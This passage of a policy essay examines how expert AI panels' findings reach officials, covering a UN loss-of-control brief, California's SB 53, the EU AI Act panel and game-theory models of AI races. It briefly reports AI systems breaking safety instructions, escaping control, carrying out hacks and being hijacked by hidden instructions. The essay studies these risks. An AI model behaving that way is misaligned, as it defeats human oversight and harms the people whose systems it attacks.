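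The brief also added new evidence. In July the members had written about AI systems that broke safety instructions in laboratory settings. In September Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It handled this extreme risk well, neither exaggerating it nor leaving it out. It did not predict a severe case, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

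Working quickly had drawbacks. The Panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version, and a single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. The Panel's announcement was also bolder than the July report, claiming that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) used the word "unravelling" in its first sentence.

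News coverage did not always keep the Panel's more careful wording. The Panel suggested only that AI safety might be becoming a question of collective security, not just one for companies. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a statement that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue".

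## How findings reach officials and laws

An official who learns of a panel's findings from the news may see stronger claims than the panel made. An official who reads the original may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing. Researchers have tested these steps in experiments with officials. None of the experiments used a panel's report, and only one was about AI, but they give some idea of how officials might respond to a long report written for every country.

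### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In late 2016, Brazil's association of municipalities held a convention for mayors about to start a term. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 of these mayors and randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had worked, showed an example letter and handed out a printed summary. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later.

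Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points. In the control group, 31.7% used them. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised use by about four points on average. Tax officials in the attending mayors' towns also formed more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work.

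In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, which suggests they wanted the evidence. After seeing a result, they shifted their beliefs about a third of the way towards it on average, but roughly a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

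Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked equally well. This possibility is a problem for the UN Panel, which makes no recommendations and whose report gives ministers nothing like the letter the mayors could take home and copy.

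Most mayors invited to a short talk at a convention they were already attending did not go. A panel should therefore assume that few ministers will read its full report, and put more effort into briefings and summaries that ministers can pass on to their staff.

### Good news and wide margins

Officials who read the evidence may still misinterpret it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 people, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff of the kind who brief ministers. The others were researchers or worked for aid organisations.

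Each person estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. Vivalt and Coville then showed them hypothetical results from two more studies and asked again. They randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. According to a simulation based on these results, a typical participant who saw six new studies would think the programme about 9% more effective than someone who weighed the evidence correctly. The participant's range of uncertainty would also be 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although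 they knew less about the programmes. Their biases were not measurably worse than the researchers'.

The sample included only about 84 policymakers, and the neglect of confidence intervals appears in only some versions of the analysis. It is also unclear how the bias towards good news applies to warnings. Officials might take up the UN Panel's finding on eye screening in India more readily than its findings on loss of control, but nobody has tested this.

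The results on presentation are easier to use. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, people judged a study's precision better when they saw its sample size than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. A panel could therefore add a clause to each finding saying, for example, that the result comes from one experiment with nearly a thousand pupils, as well as giving the statistical range.

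A global report also has to persuade officials that evidence from elsewhere applies to them. The Brazilian officials gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than American ones. But Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and districts preferred research from places similar to their own. A panel cannot find a local study for each of 193 countries, but it can always say where a result comes from. The UN Panel's summary did not say that its figure on new kinds of jobs came from the United States.

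### Emails about AI to American legislators

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators' offices. Some emails told a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers tracked whether recipients clicked the links, signed up for a webinar on AI, and attended it.

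In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), emails containing expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control emails, and emails containing stories increased it by 34%. This difference is too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics attracted as much interest as emails about economic competition.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislatures with more staff and money responded more. If the same is true of governments, the countries that most need a panel's report will be the least likely to open it. But legislators in states without any AI law were more responsive than others, so inexperience alone does not seem to deter legislators.

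A click is weak evidence of influence because it shows attention, not belief. The percentages are also relative, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 28% increase would bring the figure to only 6.4%. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when few legislators had taken a position on AI. American AI policy looked bipartisan in its early years, but *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how such issues become partisan. A legislator who already has a party line may react differently to the same email.

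*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* reports that stories meant to win state legislators' support for public spending on childcare sometimes reduced it. A panel's safest use of stories is probably to make documented findings memorable, as the mistranslated Tigrinya sentence about antibiotics does well.

Personal briefings can influence legislators' actions as well as their attention. In an experiment described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. These legislators had a specific decision to make, whereas people who receive an annual report rarely do.

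### The Office of Technology Assessment

Governments can employ experts so that they are available when a decision comes up. The US Congress did this in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office had about 140 permanent staff and consulted outside specialists for each study. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The reports usually set out several policy options without choosing one.

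In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost around $22 million a year, and it closed that September. Critics complained that its studies duplicated other agencies' work and often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Some Republicans also resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plans. The office had a balanced board and tended to avoid making recommendations, but this did not protect it. A body that depends on a yearly budget vote needs enough politicians who want to keep it, and a reputation for fairness does not guarantee their support.

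Congress now gets technical advice from several places. The Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has assessed generative AI, among other subjects. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes short briefings. Some members also bring in specialists temporarily. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Kiri Wagstaff (2026), who had worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes advising Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024.

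An adviser in a senator's office can explain a bill the afternoon before the vote, which no international panel can do. But this adviser served only one of 100 senators, and the office loses that expertise when the adviser leaves. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the agency by funding it again.

### From a California report to SB 53

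In California, a commissioned report led quickly to a law. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June.

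The group took no position on any bill. But in July Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a more modest bill, SB 53, to include several of the group's proposals. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

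| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| **Openness about safety practices** | Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| **A system for reporting harmful incidents** | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too |
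| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Companies may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers |
| **Evaluation by third parties** | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but need not use any |
| **Legal protection for independent researchers who test models** | Nothing |
| **Openness about how developers obtain training data** | Nothing |

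Independent audits were the main provision that legislators cut from SB 53 before the final vote. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Without that requirement, outsiders learn what a company says about its own safety work but have no new right to check it.

Legislators also departed from the advice on which companies to cover. The experts were sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model. The revenue limit exempts such a company from the strictest duties. Legislators understandably wanted the limit because it protects start-ups from paperwork, but it does not follow from the evidence in the report.

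The report clearly influenced the text of the law. SB 53 mentions the expert group in its opening findings and repeats, almost word for word, its principle that rules should balance AI's benefits against material risks. It is less clear that the report caused the law. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and yearly audits, so Wiener did not need the experts to suggest them. SB 53 was also milder and met less resistance from industry, and Newsom might have signed a similar bill without the report. The experts probably contributed most by showing Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, which parts of it he could defend.

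### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU has gone further by making scientific advice part of its enforcement procedure. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel under the AI Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The members, most of whom work in universities, chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Bengio, who has a role in the two international assessments, is also a member.

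The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bans members from having contracts with AI providers as well as jobs with them. Unlike the UN, the Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. That quota suits a body serving European law, but it would prevent the UN from using the same design.

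The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern, and needs a simple majority. That is 31 votes on a full panel. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the Commission.

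An alert is a request for the Commission to consider using its powers, which it can decline to do. The Commission may demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk. It may also classify the model as posing a systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Officials make the decision, which is reasonable because they have to defend it in court.

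Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until two months before that date, so for most of the year nobody could send an alert.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, but no alert. The members met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel could have issued an alert confidentially, since its members often cannot disclose what they learn about companies.

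OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacking incidents in the summer of 2026 before the public found out, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October the AI Office was looking into both companies, although lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An alert may not have been needed, since it would have told the Commission little it did not already know. It would be more useful if a developer stayed silent, or if the Commission knew of a danger and was reluctant to act.

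Yet if a developer stayed silent, the panel might not know about the danger either. No member works inside a company where such a danger might first come to light. To get documents from a company, the member in charge of a task needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether to pass the request on.

The panel may have more influence through ordinary advice than through alerts. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the AI Act as able to keep up with events and pointed to the panel's recommendations, according to the news site Arab48. At the time, the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures. The panel's advice on what to ask those companies and how to judge their answers could affect many models.

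### Crediting a report with a decision

The findings that visibly led to action reached people who had a decision to make and something specific to adopt. The mayors had a letter to copy, the legislators in Zelizer's study had a bill to support, and Newsom had a veto to follow up. Legal force seems to have mattered less so far. The California experts' work had no legal force, but it is easier to trace in law than the EU panel's. However, the EU panel had existed for only six months by December.

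Even these comparisons may overstate the experts' influence. A governor who asks for advice on AI rules probably already wants to sign some, and a legislator who borrows a report's wording might have voted the same way without it. Politicians also have a reason to cite experts for decisions they made on other grounds. Interviews and early drafts can show when an idea entered a bill, but not what would have happened without the report.

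Hjort and colleagues could answer that question for tax reminders because they had a control group. The UN Panel gives its report to every government on the same day, which is fair but leaves no control group. It could instead offer personal briefings to a random half of the UN's member states and brief the rest a year later. But 193 states are a small sample. If the briefings raised adoption of a measure from 32% to 42%, as in Brazil, the experiment would fail to detect the effect about two times in three.

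## How shared knowledge changes the incentive to cooperate

Officials who believe a panel's findings may still hesitate to act on them unless other countries do too. Bengio and colleagues note that countries find it harder to put safety before speed when they think others are not adopting comparable measures. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when better evidence removes this obstacle and when it makes things worse.

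### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

In this example, two states each choose between restraining their AI companies and letting them race. Restraint could mean holding back the most powerful models until testers have checked the safeguards. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other's are the same. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for the state | Before new evidence | Racing alone looks worse | Mutual racing looks worse too |
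|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **It races alone** | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **It restrains alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the new evidence, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the other shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the other also races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because even a state that is certain the other will show restraint does better by racing.

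Now a panel finds convincing evidence that a state racing alone would probably lose control of some of its own systems, which lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. Each state is now better off showing restraint if the other does, but it is still better off racing if the other races. This is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

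The payoffs determine how confident a state must be that the other state will show restraint before doing so itself. If *q* is the chance that the other state shows restraint, restraint has an average payoff of 4*q*, and racing has an average payoff of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, so *q* must be at least 2/3. If the evidence also lowers the payoff from mutual racing to 1, the average payoff from racing becomes 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, and the required chance falls to 1/2.

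Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed. If two states each see a 40% chance that the other will show restraint, both will race and each will get a payoff of 1, when mutual restraint would have given each of them 4.

The evidence also has to reach both states. If one state has seen it and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has too, it should still race. A rival that has not seen the evidence still believes racing is always better, so there is at most a 50% chance that it will hold back, which is less than the required 2/3. A secret briefing cannot solve this problem, but a public report that every government receives on the same day at least lets each of them know that the others have it. This may be the best argument for an international panel over national intelligence. Each government also has to think that its rival believes the report.

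An honest panel's findings could also weaken the incentive to cooperate. If the panel found that AI was safer or more profitable than people had thought, the value of racing alone could rise from 3 back to 5.

Developers' public statements do not reveal whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers fit an assurance game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer still prefers a general pause to a general race and could say the same thing while planning to carry on once its rivals had stopped.

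### Who suffers if something goes wrong

In the table, the danger falls only on states that race, so a state that restrains alone always gets 0. But an engineered pandemic or an out-of-control AI system would cross borders. To account for this, we can return to the payoffs before the new evidence and subtract a loss *h* from both states whenever at least one of them races.

If the other state races, racing is better by 2 points, however large *h* is, because the loss occurs either way. If the other state holds back, holding back is better by *h* − 1. A state should hold back when *q*(*h* − 1) ≥ 2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the other state holds back. This means that *q* must be at least 2/(1 + *h*), which is 2/3 for a loss of 2 and 1/5 for a loss of 9. The required chance never reaches zero, so a state that is sure its rival will race has no reason to hold back, even if the loss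 would be catastrophic.

The result changes if every racing state adds a separate loss of *h*. A state's own restraint then always spares it that loss, and once *h* exceeds 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the other does. The same size of risk can make racing a losing choice for each state if the risks add up, but produce an assurance game if they do not. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which discusses AI that builds better AI, compares these two cases and suggests that the truth probably lies between them.

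A panel could therefore help by studying both how great a danger is and whether a second developer adds to it. How much a second developer adds probably differs between risks. The risks of accidents at two separate laboratories should roughly add up. But once somebody has published a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a second such model adds much less danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how much danger it takes to restrain two rival firms that can change their pace of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the simplest version of the model, this risk is constant.

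Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 10%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed, which sets the safe pace. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by 5 percentage points a year, half the difference between 20% and 10%. They can sustain the safe pace only if the yearly risk of disaster is at least 5%. A firm that is ahead and slows down while its rival races gives up half of its own 20%, so once the risk exceeds 10% a year, it is better off slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 5% and 10%, racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, as in an assurance game. Evidence that raised both firms' estimates of this risk from 3% to 7% would therefore make restraint possible but would not ensure it. Fudenberg and Koh think the results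 might also apply to the United States and China.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in which everyone would suffer the catastrophe, while the winner would take nearly all of the gains. In this model, the size of the risk does not affect the decision to deploy. A greater risk only widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. If the model is right, a panel's warnings will not slow the race.

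The result depends on second place being worth almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts more weight on the dangers to the winner and gives mutual restraint 5 points, racing alone 3, restraining alone 0, and mutual racing between 0 and 3. With those payoffs, a state never needs more than 60% confidence that its rival will show restraint for restraint to be its own better choice. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other.

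These papers differ mainly on the payoffs. Scientists can study how likely the winner of an AI race is to lose control of its own system, but they have no special knowledge of how much the United States should care about beating China.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the two states differ in ability and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would do them little harm, and both pause, without needing to trust each other, if they think the harm would be great enough. Between these levels of expected harm, the states often face an assurance game, but the same evidence can also lead the leader to pause and the laggard to race, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

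### Paying to avoid a disaster

People in experiments respond to a shared danger if they know where it begins. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

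There were four versions of the game, with ten groups in each:

| What the groups knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| **They needed 150 chips to avoid losing €15 each** | 8 | 151 |
| **They needed 150 chips, and the loss would be between €10 and €20** | 10 | 156 |
| **They needed between 100 and 200 chips to avoid losing €15 each** | 0 | 77 |
| **Both the number of chips and the loss were uncertain** | 0 | 80 |

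When the students knew the threshold, each had a strong reason to contribute. Barrett, in the theory behind the experiments, writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the other nine had bought 135 chips, the tenth needed to buy 15 to reach it, at a cost of €6. Stopping one chip short would have saved that student €1 but lost them €15.

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, this enforcement disappears. Once a group has 100 chips, another €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets back 20 cents for each euro while the group as a whole gets back €2, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma again.

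The same calculation shows how precisely scientists must locate the threshold. If it lies within a range of *R* chips, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to the buyer, which covers its price only if *R* is below about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ranges narrower and wider than this. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed.

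Pledges also became less reliable as uncertainty about the threshold grew. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. This fell to 80% with the narrowest range, 55% with the next and 18% with the widest. The paper reports 500 students, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match the 2012 results, so these are probably the same groups and not a replication.

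A warning that arrives halfway through the game may also help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. At first, all the groups with an uncertain threshold knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of them learned that it lay between $108 and $132. These groups paid in $124 on average, and 70% of them reached the expected threshold of $120. Groups that got no warning paid in $101 on average, and 30% reached $120. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, made little difference. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

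These results are discouraging for AI, because nobody can say at what level of ability an AI system would escape control. Governments can set a threshold, as California did at 10²⁶ computing operations, but nothing terrible happens to a developer that trains a model slightly above it, so fear of catastrophe won't keep developers below it. The risk may also rise gradually, with no single danger point that states would cooperate to avoid. States would need some other penalty for racing. Barrett and Dannenberg mention the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

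More encouragingly, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, so governments may not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI disaster would be. However, the students all knew that the loss would be at least €10, while some AI experts doubt that there is any serious danger. The students could also buy extra chips to make up for a member who contributed too little, whereas a state cannot make up for a rival's dangerous AI system by being extra careful with its own.

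According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The experiments also suggest that such talks could achieve a lot if both sides already prefer mutual restraint, but much less if each would break its pledge.

### How knowing who leads can raise the risk

Better information can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is the level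 of enmity, from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. The laggard would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*, the probability that its system works. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is more attractive when *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety down to *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

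With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It would get the same payoff by accepting defeat, since half of 0.4 is also 0.2. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe, while a lead of 0.05 would raise the chance of disaster to 90%.

The danger therefore comes from races that the teams know are close. A strong team that knows only its own capability can relax, because it is probably ahead. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it has to cut corners however strong it is. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities fall at random between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

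| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with enmity 1 and maximum capability 2 | With enmity 0.5 and maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, not even their own** | 0% | 50% |
| **Only their own capability** | 33% | 78% |
| **Both capabilities** | 42% | 67% |

In both examples, the risk is lowest when no company knows anyone's capability, but every AI company knows something about its own. The realistic comparison is between companies that know only their own capability and companies that also know each other's. Making capabilities public raises the risk in the first example and lowers it in the second, so the effect depends on the numbers used.

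*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the original model, in which the team with the higher score always wins. Here a higher score only raises the chance of winning, and a number called decisiveness measures by how much. Public information is then riskier than private information only if decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the main simulation. At that level, a 0.2 advantage in the final score gives a team a 77% chance of winning. Below it, cutting corners gains a team less, and public knowledge makes the race safer by showing weak teams that they are far behind.

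Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with two Cold War cases, which they chose as examples and which therefore don't test the model. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest figures might have prevented some of this buildup. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, accurate news of a close race made the Americans hurry, and they launched their own satellite in January 1958.

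*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of this more directly by having pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not measurably change how often people chose unsafe development. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so.

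The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only some versions of an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about a shared catastrophe. Still, it suggests that news about a rival may affect behaviour more than a revised estimate of the danger.

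### Shared hazards and relative positions

A panel can tell governments about a hazard they all face or about who is ahead. In the models, evidence of a common hazard can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but evidence that two rivals are nearly level can make both less careful. This suggests treating the two kinds of knowledge differently.

A single result often reveals both what AI can do and who leads in developing it. When Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, other governments learned that AI could now do this and that an American company had built the system. By contrast, the experiment in which hidden instructions took over programming assistants reveals little about who leads, but every country that uses such assistants can act on the finding.

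A panel could report that at least one system has a dangerous ability without naming the developer. This would make the finding harder to check. It would hide little about models on sale, because anyone can compare those, but more about models that companies have not released. The UN Panel could also leave out national rankings where they add nothing to a finding, though it can hardly describe who has access to computing power without saying that most of it is in the United States.

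*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research may expose sensitive technology or improve a rival's AI. For example, a method that stops an AI agent from making mistakes during a long task makes the agent safer, but also more useful to an army. Test methods and descriptions of failures are probably easier to share than techniques for building better systems.

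Once states have agreed to slow down, secrecy about their positions becomes a problem because each needs to know whether a rival is pulling ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a firm that can build up a lead with an internal model before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. Information about positions may therefore be needed to sustain an agreement, even though it could worsen a race beforehand. States could reduce this tension by giving the information to inspectors in confidence instead of publishing it.

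Detecting a rival's stop faster does not always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms whose decision to stop is permanent, and assume that each has some doubt about whether its rival is rational enough to stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, quicker news of a rival's stop can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when the news travels fast enough.

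### Companies, repeated choices and different aims

The analysis so far treats each state as a single player. Several leading developers compete within the United States alone, so a government that wants restraint first has to impose it at home. Having more competitors also makes restraint harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the best team's average lead over the second-best falls from a third of the maximum capability with two teams to a sixth with five. When teams' capabilities are public and both enmity and maximum capability are set to 1, this raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

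A state with more rivals also has less reason to trust that all of them will show restraint. Suppose a state has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to show restraint, and that one rival racing is enough to spoil the result, even if a panel has persuaded the other four. The chance that all five show restraint is 59%, which is below the 2/3 needed in the first assurance game.

The assumption of a single decision is too pessimistic because states that meet again can punish a breach, which can sustain cooperation even in the original prisoner's dilemma. A state that always restrains gets 4 in every round. If it races, it gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, because the other state stops cooperating. Let *w* be the value it places on a point in the next round compared with a point now. Restraint is worthwhile if 4/(1 − *w*) is at least 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). This simplifies to *w*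 ≥ 1/3, and most governments are probably that patient.

But if the other state takes four rounds to notice the breach, *w* must be at least 0.76. And if one round of racing could bring permanent dominance or a catastrophe, there may be no later round to punish the breach. Repetition therefore helps most with gradual problems, such as weak security standards, and least with the extreme risks that worry many AI researchers.

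The states may also value the same outcome differently. After reading the same report, one state might value racing alone at 3, while another, which cares more about being first, might still value it at 5. The second state will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, even though both accept every fact in the report.

A deal might persuade the second government to hold back even if more evidence about the hazard does not. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the example, the second government would hold back if the deal raised its payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to more than 5 and it was confident enough that the first government would hold back too. For AI, the leader might offer medical models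 or computing power. Both sides would need to know roughly who was ahead to agree on terms.

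## How states could check each other's commitments on AI

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It could give enough confidence to a state that will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, considers verification impossible with China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

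Sacks is largely right about strict agreements today. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify that partners in a joint AI project were using pooled resources properly. They are least hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, which they expect would remain hard to verify even after five years.

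### The traces of a large training run

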